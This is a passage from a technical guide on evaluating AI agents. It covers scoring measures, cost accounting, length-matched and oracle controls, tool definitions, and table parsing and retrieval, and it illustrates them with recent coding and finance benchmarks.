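Normalised gain comes from physics teaching. Hake wanted to compare courses regardless of how much students knew at the start, according to *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019). But *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) concluded that the measure overcorrects and favours classes with high starting scores. Other researchers argue that this apparent bias comes from ignoring differences in students' reasoning ability.

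Normalised gain exaggerates small changes when the starting score is near 100%. A rise from 20% to 40% gives a normalised gain of 25%, while a rise from 96% to 98% gives 50%. In a test with 50 tasks, that second rise is one more success, and one more failure instead would have given −50%. For an agent that starts at 100%, normalised gain is undefined. It can also rank agents differently from the gain in points. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of written procedures, GLM 5.1 gained more points than Gemini 3.1 Pro (25.7 against 24.8) but had the lower normalised gain (38.1% against 38.7%).

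Testers also need to record cost and time, because scaffolds with similar pass rates can differ greatly in both. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between three scaffolds running the same model, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. Cost per solved task is total spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose an attempt by the firm's agent costs $0.40 without the rule and $0.60 with it. The 20 attempts then cost $8 for 10 successes without the rule, or $0.80 each, and $12 for 14 successes with it, or $0.86 each. If checking each answer also takes $5 of someone's working time, the cost per success becomes $10.80 without the rule and $8.00 with it. When checking is expensive, a more accurate agent is usually worth some extra spending on computing.

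Each extra success can also cost much more than the average. In Liu and Han's runs with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the scaffold Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per success, and OpenCode solved 36 at 1.36 yuan. Claude Code's five extra successes therefore cost about 25 yuan each, and a difference of five successes could easily be due to chance.

### Trajectories and held-out tasks

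Testers can't tell from scores alone why one scaffold did better, so they need to read trajectories, especially for tasks whose outcome changed. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. Liu and Han found that 34 of its attempts had ended when a response hit a length limit, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode does not. Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the 73 affected tasks, twice under each limit. Passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, which is consistent with the limit lowering OpenCode's score but could still be chance (*p* = 0.076). If the limit is the cause, an engineer could fix the problem by changing one setting instead of abandoning the scaffold.

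The last step is to confirm the result on held-out tasks, which played no part in designing or choosing the scaffold. Engineers usually try many versions and keep the one with the best score, but that score is partly luck. If seven scaffolds are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points each, the top score will on average be about 4 points too high. Engineers also fix the failures they see, and those fixes may work only on the tasks where the failures occurred.

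To test this kind of selection, Yao and colleagues chose the best of seven scaffolds for each model on some of the Harness-Bench tasks, then compared these choices with a single scaffold for all models on the remaining, held-out tasks. Matching scaffolds to models raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.53 to 2.73 points but barely changed the average score. Scale Labs made this separation strict in HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark where language models improve another agent's scaffold on a fixed budget without access to the held-out tasks at any point in the search.

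### Two useful controls

Testing an agent with and without a change cannot show which feature of the change mattered. For example, adding a page of instructions gives the model advice but also makes its input longer, and extra text can distract a model. A length-matched control separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the added length by replacing the instructions with text of the same length and format that is useless for the task.

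In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) had a model write a skill for each of four kinds of data work, such as cleaning data or writing database queries. The control was a guide to setting up office supplies, within 1% of the real skill's length in tokens. Over 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the office-supply guide. The difference between the real skill and the guide was 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +3.4, so there is no sign that the skill's content helped. But Huang did not include a skill written by an expert, so we can't tell whether these tasks could have shown the benefit of a good skill. Where possible, testers should include one change that they are confident will work.

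With this control, the total effect splits exactly into two parts:

(with skill − without) = (with useless text − without) + (with skill − with useless text).

*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) used this to study public skills for web development. Each model did slightly worse with the skills, but for different reasons.

| Model | Total effect (points) | Due to length | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
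| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The skill's content helped Qwen, but less than its length hurt, so a shorter skill might have helped overall. For GPT-5.1, shortening the skill would probably achieve little, and the advice itself would need revising. Effects of about one point are small and need confirming. The control is also not perfectly neutral, since a model may try to follow irrelevant instructions.

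An oracle condition measures how much a perfect version of one step would improve the score. The tester does that step for the agent, for example by pasting in the right page of a filing, and leaves the rest to the agent. If the score barely moves, improving that step is probably not worth the effort yet. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if an image agrees with facts about the world. One agent's accuracy was 18.5% with no help, 23.7% when given only the name of the thing to check, 31.9% when given only the attribute in question, and 50.0% when given only the evidence. With all three it reached 74.9%, a larger gain than the three separate gains added together, so testers should try aids in combination as well as alone.

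The remaining 25% of errors persisted even though the agent had everything it was supposed to find, so better search could not have fixed them. The test does not establish what caused each one. An agent using a real search tool may also score well below the oracle result.

The help must also not contain the answer. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026), a study of IT support questions, distinguishes between supplying relevant passages from the product manuals and supplying the conclusions that lead directly to the answer. An agent that succeeds only with the conclusions probably has trouble working from the passages to an answer.

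*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used both controls on 18 questions about details documented in a large library of skills, such as the dose of a reagent in a particular study. Four models scored 0% with no skill, with irrelevant skills of matched length, and with skills that a keyword search picked from the library. When the researchers inserted the right skill, the models scored between 61% and 78%. The library contained the right skills, but the search missed them because it looked only at titles. The researchers chose facts that the models could not know, so the size of the gain does not carry over to ordinary work.

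### A worked case: "Harness or Model?"

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model solves more coding tasks under its maker's own scaffold than under a neutral one that works with many providers. The 80 tasks were private or recent enough to be missing from the models' training data. Sixty-one were changes to a company's existing code (repository tasks), and 19 were programming contest problems. Each task ran twice under each scaffold. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were as follows.

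| Tasks | Maker's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |

The overall result favours neither scaffold, but it does not show that they are equally good, because the interval runs from a 10-point disadvantage for the maker's scaffold to a 7.5-point advantage. A company should decide before testing how small a difference would change its choice. This test was too small for a company for which five points would matter.

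The average also combines two opposite effects, since (61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 is about −1.2. If the test had included equal numbers of both kinds of task, the same results would have put the maker's scaffold about 7 points ahead. A company should therefore weight the results by its own mix of work, and it needs enough tasks of each kind to do so.

Arjmandi had originally expected differences by type of task, but chose to compare repository and contest tasks after seeing the results. When Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels among the tasks many times, a gap as large as the real one appeared only about three times in a thousand. This calculation ignores the other ways of splitting the tasks, such as by codebase, length or difficulty. If someone tries ten independent splits and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 −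 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Arjmandi could not reconstruct how many splits were considered. The pattern also did not appear with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest task under both scaffolds. Arjmandi therefore treats the split as a hypothesis for a new test, with the groups fixed beforehand, more contest tasks and three attempts at each.

The way a test scores timed-out attempts can also change which scaffold appears better. The software cancelled any attempt after 20 minutes, and the grader then checked whatever code the agent had written. Across all the models in the study, 81 attempts timed out, and 22 of them had already produced a correct patch. With Opus 4.8, 32 of 160 attempts timed out on the neutral scaffold and one on the maker's scaffold. Eleven of the 32 passed. If Arjmandi had counted them as failures, the neutral scaffold's score would have been about 43% instead of 50%, and the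 maker's scaffold would have appeared to lead. Testers should decide how to score timed-out attempts before they start, and report correct results and finished attempts separately. Someone waiting for an agent cares about both, and an agent that keeps working on a correct patch may lack a stopping rule.

Arjmandi also had to withdraw the cost figures in an August draft. Some software counts cached text (already processed text that providers discount) as input tokens, and some does not. The study's accounting treated the neutral scaffold's count as excluding cached tokens, so it added them a second time. An attempt with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, was recorded as having 1,950. A second error charged some cached text twice. After the corrections, the recorded cost per solved task for Opus 4.8 fell from $39.11 to $5.07 under the neutral scaffold and from $3.53 to $3.10 under the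 maker's scaffold.

On the corrected figures, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi then compared the recorded totals with the money actually spent. They matched within 4% for OpenAI, but 25% to 29% of the Anthropic spending was missing from the records, probably because 58 attempts had ended without a usage record. Depending on which scaffold the missing money belonged to, the neutral one could have cost 0.7 to 2.3 times as much, so it is unclear which scaffold cost more. Anyone comparing costs should check how each program counts tokens, log the usage of attempts that crash, and reconcile the total with the bill.

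Arjmandi lowered the limit on the length of tool results from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 tasks, and costs did not clearly change. But the records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether any result had been long enough for the new limit to apply. Testers need to confirm from the trajectories that a change took effect before concluding that it does nothing.

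## Choosing tools and data connections

Tools are the main way to give an agent information it needs but cannot otherwise reach. They also affect how the agent works, because short text descriptions are its only guide to the actions it can take. The wording of those descriptions and the format of the results can matter as much as the data itself.

### What the model sees of a tool

A tool definition has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the inputs, their types and which are required. The model never sees the program behind the tool, so it must choose a tool and fill in the inputs using only the definition. Before running a request, the software can check it against the schema and reject it if a required input, such as a company name, is missing.

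Many companies now offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a scaffold fetch a list of tools from an outside service and call them. According to modelcontextprotocol.info's *Writing Effective MCP Tools*, the protocol sets some rules for names, schemas and errors, but does not cover how to write definitions that help a model pick the right tool. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends building a prototype of a tool and then testing how well agents use it.

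Suppose a firm writes a tool that looks up figures for Harrow and Pell, the two invented retailers. It has several choices to make.

| Part of the tool | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | get_data | get_annual_income_item |
| Description of the year input | "Year" | "Fiscal year, named after the calendar year in which it ends" |
| Check on the item | Accepts any text and returns the closest match | Accepts only items on a fixed list |
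| Result | The whole income statement | The figure, its unit and any notes attached to it |
| Error message | "Error 400" | "No item called 'operating profit'. Try 'operating income'." |

The better version would have returned the note about Pell's store closures with the operating income. Its shorter result also saves money on every later turn. The fixed list lets the tool reject a bad request, so the agent learns of the mistake instead of receiving a plausible but wrong figure with no sign of error. Error messages should also make clear whether a retry might work. In tests for *ComplexMCP* (2026), models often abandoned a task after a temporary fault when they could have retried or found a workaround.

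Designers must also decide how much each tool does. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Microsoft's finance and operations software with 21 tools. Thirteen operate the program's screens, for example by opening a form or clicking a control. Six find and change records directly, and two find and run actions on the server. Editing a record through the screens takes several calls, any of which could fail. A direct edit takes fewer calls, but the agent has to know which fields to change.

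### Lessons from coding agents

The best early evidence on tool design comes from software repair. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, credit SWE-agent with first showing by experiment that the interface matters even when the model stays the same. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent in 2024, giving GPT-4 Turbo a few commands for viewing, searching and editing code. It fixed 18% of 300 bugs from open-source projects, compared with 11% when the same model had only an ordinary command line. They then changed one command at a time.

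| Command | Version | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| View a file | 100 lines at a time (standard) | 18.0% |
| | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Edit a file | Rejects edits that break the code's syntax (standard) | 18.0% |
| | Accepts any edit | 15.0% |
| Search | One short list of all matches (standard) | 18.0% |
| | No search command | 15.7% |
| | One match at a time | 12.0% |

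The agent did worse with a search command that showed one match at a time than with no search command, because it tended to page through every match and run out of budget. If about 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, as Liu and Han found on their hard tasks, the standard error for 300 tasks is about 2 points. Differences of 5 or 6 points are then fairly convincing, but those of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

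Agentless, which Xia, Deng and colleagues released a few months later, removed the agent's freedom to choose its next step. A program prompts the model to locate the code that needs changing and write several possible fixes, then selects one using tests and a vote. It fixed 32% of the same 300 bugs, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 each. Agentless used a newer model than the SWE-agent runs above, so the scaffold does not explain the whole difference. The method also requires knowing the steps in advance, which is realistic for fixing a bug but less so for answering an analyst's question, where the next step depends on what the last document contained.

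Developers now train models to use tools, as Guo and colleagues describe, so a plain command line is a much stronger starting point than it was in 2024. Shared formats such as MCP have also made it easy to give an agent hundreds of tools. The practical problem is now more often choosing which tools to include than building a good search command.

### Running code as a tool

A model that does arithmetic in prose is predicting digits, and mistakes become more likely as the numbers get longer or the calculation takes more steps. Suppose Pell's revenue grew from $1,870 million to $2,500 million over five years. Its average annual growth was (2,500 / 1,870)^(1/5) − 1, or 5.98%. Instead of predicting the fifth root, a model with a code tool can write one line that the computer runs accurately and a colleague can check.

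In 2022, Chen, Ma and colleagues proposed program-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and ordinary software runs it. Across eight sets of mathematics and finance questions, accuracy was about 12% higher on average than when the model reasoned in prose. Current agents can also read the program's output or error message, correct the code and run it again. The answer can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong, for example if the operating income figure still includes a one-off charge.

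Firms can also turn a whole procedure into code. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that handles system alarms by following a written procedure. Using 1,500 past alarms, the study compared having a second model reason through the procedure's checks with running them as fixed programs. The programs cut the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. The second model had sometimes used a measure similar to the one in the procedure but not the same, and sometimes reached the right conclusion but reported it wrongly to the main agent.

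Code can also call other tools. Anthropic points out that direct tool calls use up context for every definition and every result, and that agents scale better when they write code to make the calls. An agent that needs the average margin of 40 retailers can write a loop that looks up each margin and prints the average. But the model sees only what the program prints, so the loop should also report any retailer with missing data.

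Agents do not always use the code tools they have. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), when tasks required an outside function, nearly all the models' mistakes were failures to make a needed call. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 had underuse rates of 43% and 44%. Agents may also calculate when they should not. In the study of financial data below, some agents retrieved the correct half-year figure, then made it wrong by adjusting it to fit calendar dates. Agents probably still do much of their mental arithmetic in small steps, such as converting thousands to millions while writing the final answer. A scaffold can catch some of these errors by checking the answer's figures against program outputs as well as sources.

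### A database against web search

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, measured how much a direct connection to financial data helps. They wrote 500 questions about companies in 41 countries, each asking for one number, such as a German chemical company's stock of raw materials at the end of 2020. All the agents could search the web. Some also had three database tools, which found the company, listed the data available for it, and fetched the value for a given period. Kim and Huang also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which produced 14 combinations. Another model marked each answer right or wrong.

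| Model | Reasoning | Web search only | With database | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Less | 23.0% | 88.0% | 65.0 |
| | More | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Less | 51.2% | 80.2% | 29.0 |
| | More | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less | 64.0% | 86.6% | 22.6 |
| | More | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less | not tested | 81.8% | – |
| | More | not tested | 86.0% | – |

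With more reasoning, the database raised Claude Opus's accuracy by 71 points, GPT-5.2's by 18 and Gemini's by 21. Much of Claude's larger gain was due to its weak web tool, which returned only snippets of pages, while the tools for GPT-5.2 and Gemini could open whole pages and read PDFs. Claude also gave no definite answer on 55% of the questions, sometimes after a search had returned the right figure, because it could not confirm it in a primary source. This caution was scored the same as a wrong number, although many analysts would prefer it. The gains of about 20 points are therefore a better guide to how much a database would help an agent with good web access.

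Even those gains are probably larger than analysts would see in ordinary work. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and they drew all the questions from it, so the connected agents always had access to the answer. An analyst's questions will often be about things no database holds, such as the reason for Pell's store closures. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may search the web better.

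The remaining errors show why tool descriptions matter. Claude Opus with the database and more reasoning made 46 mistakes, and 29 of them involved the wrong period. For example, the database labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, but the agent asked for 2023. Company forecasts caused similar trouble because the database files them under their announcement date. When asked for the low end of a forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2022, the agent requested that quarter and got $60 million from a later announcement instead of the correct $56.5 million.

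These conventions also explain why Claude did better on American companies (93.4%) than on others (87.8%). Among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, Claude scored almost the same on both groups. Kim and Huang expect that explaining the labels in the tool descriptions would prevent most of the remaining errors, but they did not test this, though it would be easy to do.

### Ready-made figures against tools

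A second finance benchmark, *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this result. It has broader questions about large Nasdaq-listed companies, such as whether a share is overvalued. The main test used 400 questions, of which 143 concerned company accounts, 122 share prices and trading, and 135 needed both. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5.

The study compared three ways of supplying evidence. In the ready-made condition, the agent received a full set of calculated indicators, along with passages from company filings where relevant. In the tool condition, it received raw price data, and a router (a step that decides which tools to run) requested particular indicators. In the oracle condition, it received only the indicators an expert had marked as relevant. The table gives the tool condition's score minus the ready-made condition's score for four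 of the seven models.

| Model | Accounts | Trading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.74 | +0.64 | −0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.72 | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.21 | +0.34 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.35 | +0.17 | −0.14 |

Overall, six of the seven models scored lower with tools, though Llama-3.1-8B's drop was negligible. The seventh, Qwen3.8-27B, had usable results for only 12 trading questions with tools. Four models improved by a statistically reliable amount on trading questions, but every model with complete results did worse on questions about accounts.

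Agrawal and colleagues suggest that selecting tools can remove the broader context that these questions need. Their description of the conditions points to a simpler explanation. For questions about accounts, the ready-made condition supplied filings and calculated ratios, such as return on assets, while the tool condition supplied only the filings, with no tool to replace the ratios. The tools worked on price data and helped most on questions about prices.

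The two studies are therefore compatible. In FinRetrieval, the database supplied figures that the agents often could not find otherwise. In FinTradeBench, agents in the ready-made condition already had the figures that tools would have calculated, so tools could help only by narrowing down which figures to use. Narrowing did help, as the oracle condition beat the ready-made one for all seven models, by 0.17 to 0.65 points overall, even though the ready-made condition generally included the same indicators among others. Unlike a lookup question, which has one right figure, a question about whether a share is overvalued also requires the agent to decide which figures are relevant.

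For a company building an agent, this suggests calculating in advance the figures that the job nearly always needs and putting them in the agent's input. Tools are better suited to figures that nobody can predict or that would take up too much space if the scaffold supplied them all.

### How many tools to offer

Companies tend to keep adding tools after an agent goes into use. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can still do their old tasks afterwards. It arranges 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) and Agents' Last Exam (a wide range of professional software), into 17 sequences of three to six stages. Each sequence adds tools, skills or helper agents, starting with those that the most tasks need, and each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available. In the basic test, the agent starts afresh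 at every stage, so any change in its results comes from the additions or from chance.

The main measure of lost ability is called backward transfer. Let *P*ₜ,ᵢ be the pass rate at stage *t* on the tasks introduced at stage *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of those tasks, and let *T* be the last stage. Then

backward transfer = Σ *n*ᵢ (*P*_T,ᵢ − *P*ᵢ,ᵢ) / Σ *n*ᵢ,

with both sums running from the first stage to the one before last. Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 tasks when they first appear and 10 of them at the end. It also solves 4 of the 20 tasks introduced next, and 5 of those at the end. Its total has gone from 16 to 15 out of 60, a backward transfer of −1.7 points. Ke and colleagues report a relative version, which presumably divides the change by the starting pass rate. In this example that would give about −6%.

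The largest relative loss in pass rate, 34.7%, came from adding helper agents when OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, worked on tasks from Agents' Last Exam. With all the helpers available, the agent passed only 4.2% of 63 tasks, or fewer than three, so the loss would amount to one or two tasks per run. The pass rate also varied by about 2 percentage points between runs. The worst losses from adding tools (5.3%) and skills (4.0%) were much smaller. An overview in the same paper gives larger drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helpers, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

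The finding that helpers cause trouble is still plausible because the researchers also examined how the failures happened. The lead agent had no tools of its own and had to pass work to specialists, each responsible for one kind of record or software. On the office tasks, it often failed a task it had previously solved because it stopped calling a specialist it still needed. Calling new, irrelevant specialists was not the main cause. Even when the lead agent called every specialist required, 78% to 86% of attempts failed, so most of the difficulty lay in dividing the work and combining the results.

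Using helper agents at all may also have lowered accuracy. On 148 office tasks, Codex passed 18.9% when it used the tools directly. On 148 tasks from the same three business areas, it passed 6.5% with only the helpers each task needed and 8.8% with all the helpers. The two sets of tasks may not match one for one, but the gap is large enough to favour giving one agent the tools before splitting the work among several.

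On 454 office tasks, an agent using GPT-5 passed 26.0% when it had only the tools marked as necessary for each task, and 30.2% when it had the full catalogue available at that stage. The extra tools may have let it look up or check things that the marked set did not cover. But token use rose from 27.2 million to 75.8 million, or roughly 2.5 million extra tokens for each of the about 19 additional tasks it passed. At the final stage, the catalogues held between 28 and 178 tools, and an average task needed about seven.

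Other studies found that extra tools can lower an agent's success rate or make no difference. In *ComplexMCP*, several of the four models tested, all now old, succeeded less often as the researchers added irrelevant tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) removed data connections from an agent working on 25 problems with computer systems. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 with access to logs, team chat and a project tracker, 9 with only the logs, and 6 with no connections. With so few problems, these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the chat or the tracker helped.

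The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions take up. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set of 58 tools whose definitions took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. The definitions of the 29 tools in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) took up little more than 2,000 tokens, or about 70 each. Long definitions are worth shortening even when there are few tools, as long as they keep details such as how the database labels fiscal years.

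Very large tool collections need a search step so the model sees only the definitions that match its task. That step can fail too. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. The paper's explanation is that near-duplicates, such as two versions of a calculator with slightly different assumptions, crowd the right tool out of the search results. Merging such tools, or stating the difference in their names, is probably more useful than limiting the number of tools.

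A company adding tools should keep a set of tasks that its agent already solves. After each addition, it should rerun them with and without the new tool and compare the results.

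## Reading and retrieving from documents and tables

A database tool can return only figures that someone has already entered, but much of the information professionals need is in filings, reports and scanned pages. Software first converts these pages into text, preserving the structure of their tables. The agent then finds the right table and cell, converts the figures to the same units, checks for later revisions, and does the calculation. A mistake at one step carries through to the answer, usually without an error message.

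In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues at the data company Databricks measured how much reading and searching matter. Their benchmark has 133 questions about roughly 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins dating back to 1939. Nearly all the answers are numbers, and many require statistical calculations such as a regression.

### From a page to a table

A PDF made on a computer stores characters and their positions but usually doesn't record which numbers form a row. A scan stores only an image, so the parser must also recognise each character. Either way, the parser has to work out which heading covers which columns. The table below simplifies one that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reproduce from a bulletin. It shows US currency and coin on September 30, 1990, in billions of dollars.

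| | Currency: Total | Currency: Federal Reserve notes | Coin: Total | Coin: Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 297.50 | 296.91 | 19.63 | 2.02 |
| Held by the Treasury | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Held by Federal Reserve banks | 44.18 | 44.18 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| In circulation | 253.29 | 252.73 | 18.61 | 1.60 |

Suppose an analyst asks what share of the outstanding currency was in circulation. The answer is 253.29 / 297.50, or 85.1%. If the parser loses the sub-headers "Currency" and "Coin", it returns two columns called "Total", and an agent that picks the second one calculates 18.61 / 19.63, or 94.8%. If the parser instead merges the labels of the two "Held by" rows, the numbers below them no longer line up with their labels, so "In circulation" sits beside 44.18 and the agent answers about 15%.

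Both wrong answers come from correct arithmetic on numbers that are on the page, so a program that looks for each figure on the cited page would pass them. A better check is whether the amount outstanding minus the two holdings equals the amount in circulation, as it should in this table. This catches the shifted row but misses the lost sub-header, because the coin column adds up too.

The software also has to choose a format for the table. HTML lets one heading span several columns, so it can keep "Currency" above the columns it covers. Markdown is shorter but has only one header row. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues got around this by writing the full path into each heading, as in "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". In a database, each number becomes a record with its date, category, item and unit, so an agent can ask for coin in circulation on a given day and cannot confuse two columns called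 "Total". But someone has to design the fields and convert every table, which is hard when layouts change over eighty years. Any mistakes the parser made also end up in the database.

### Finding the right table and cell

Keyword search returns the lines that contain a given word or phrase, or ranks passages by how often they use the query's rarer words. It matches words exactly and takes little compute, but a search for "revenue" will miss a table headed "net sales".

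Vector search handles this better. A small model converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query in the same way and returns the closest passages. The weakness is that similar passages can contain different figures. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, give the example of operating expenses in the third quarters of 2019 and 2020, which a general-purpose vector search often confuses. They combine the two methods in one score:

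score = 0.7 × vector similarity + 0.3 × keyword score.

Vector search also depends on how the software splits the documents. A passage from the middle of a long table contains numbers without their headings, so Shu and colleagues store each row separately with its column headings, for example "Year: 2020 | Revenue: $5.2B".

Once the data is in a database, the agent can write a query that names the exact item and date. Other methods work step by step on tables that are still text. In Chain-of-Table, which Wang and colleagues at Google proposed in 2024, the model picks an operation from a short list, such as selecting rows, adding a column, grouping or sorting. A program carries it out, and the model receives the resulting table before choosing the next operation. For the currency question, the model would keep the rows "Outstanding" and "In circulation", then the right column, leaving two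 numbers. Current agents usually write a single program that performs all the operations. Neither approach can restore a sub-header that the parser has lost.

Early finance benchmarks left out most of the search for relevant information. FinQA (2021) has 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large American companies, and TAT-QA (2021) has 16,552 questions that combine tables with the surrounding text. Both supply the relevant passage with each question. FinanceBench (2023) asks about company filings. These benchmarks mainly measured whether a model could read a table and calculate from it, which was difficult at the time. According to Shu and colleagues, a model trained on FinQA answered 61.2% of its questions correctly when given the right context.

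### Units and revised figures

An agent that finds the right cells may still be unable to compare them. In the Treasury's bulletins, a 1941 table of customs duties is in thousands of dollars, and a 1980 table of government debt is in millions. If the parser drops the line that states the unit, an agent that compares a figure from each table will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Published figures also change. The September 2013 bulletin gives US liabilities to foreigners for several earlier months, and the December issue revises those figures. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues told their agents to use the latest revision and not to rely on the first match, but the agents often stopped at the first plausible value. Attempts to force a check for revisions led the agents to search repeatedly, fill their context windows, and lose track of results they had already confirmed.

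Company accounts raise the same issue. Suppose Pell, the invented retailer, reported revenue of $2,310 million for the year before last and then restated it as $2,280 million in its latest filing. With last year's revenue at $2,500 million, growth is 8.2% on the old figure and 9.6% on the new one. Storing each figure with its publication date and having a program select the latest is probably a dependable remedy, because the result then doesn't rely on the model checking for a newer figure. The program also needs an option for questions about the figure as first reported.

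### What parsing and retrieval each contribute

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested agents built on three models, each in its maker's own scaffold. The agents searched either the whole collection or only the pages they needed (an oracle condition for retrieval), and they read either the original PDFs or text from Databricks' parser. The table shows the share of questions answered exactly right.

| Model | Whole collection, PDFs | Whole collection, parsed text | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed text |
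|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

With GPT-5.4, parsed text alone added 20.3 points and the right pages alone added 18.8. Together they added 29.3, about 10 points (13 questions) less than they would have if they fixed separate problems. The aids probably overlap because a garbled heading matches no query, so bad text also spoils the search. An agent with clean text can find more pages by itself, and one given the right pages has only a few to convert. Parsing therefore adds 20.3 points when GPT-5.4 must search for pages, but only 10.5 when it already has the right ones.

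For Claude Opus, parsed text added 6.0 points (8 questions) and the right pages added 12.8 (17 questions). Both together added 18.8 (25 questions), exactly the sum of the separate gains. Retrieval therefore added about twice as much as parsing.

The exact sum is partly due to chance. If 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, as Liu and Han found on hard coding tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, and the overlap, the difference between two gains, has a standard error of about 4.4 points. GPT-5.4's overlap of 10 points is probably real, but the true overlap for Opus could easily be several points in either direction. Gemini's overlap of about 4 points falls in between.

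The gain from parsing is easier to get than the gain from perfect retrieval, because a company can buy a parser. Parsing also saves time. When answering from the whole collection, the three agents averaged 23.6 minutes per answer with PDFs and 3.9 minutes with parsed text. GPT-5.4's cost per question fell from $1.79 to $1.26, and its cost per solved question from about $4.96 to $2.23. Opus's cost per solved question rose from $9.46 to about $10.95, because it used more tokens reasoning over the text.

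Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report an average relative gain of 16.1% from parsing, which matches the runs in which the agents already had the right pages. Over the whole collection, which is closer to real work, the average gain was about 44%.

Parsing may look more valuable in this test than it would be elsewhere, for two reasons. First, many of the PDFs contained a hidden layer of text, which the researchers removed so that the agents had to read the pages. A company whose files are mostly recent and digital may gain less from parsing. GPT-5.4 also did about 15% worse on questions about bulletins from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, even when it had the right PDF pages. Second, none of the agents looked at the pages with the model's own vision. GPT-5.4 instead ran character-recognition software one page at a time. Showing the model an image of a doubtful page might close some of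 the gap.

Running a model as an agent did not always raise its score. GPT-5.4 also scored 65.4% in a single call when given the right parsed pages and web search. Opus scored 57.1% in a single call and 66.9% as an agent.

Later models did somewhat better. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports 50% for GPT-5.5, a record at the time. The record was presumably for the original PDFs, since agents given parsed text had already passed 56%.

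### The errors that remain

Even with clean text and the right pages, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus got about a third of the questions wrong. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or from using the wrong formula on a harder statistical question. For example, agents sometimes calculated the sample variance when the question needed the population variance. Better reading cannot fix these mistakes, but a written rule about rounding might. In other cases, agents took a value from the wrong row or column, or found the wrong historical statistic on the web. The parsed text also left out charts, which about 3% of the questions require.

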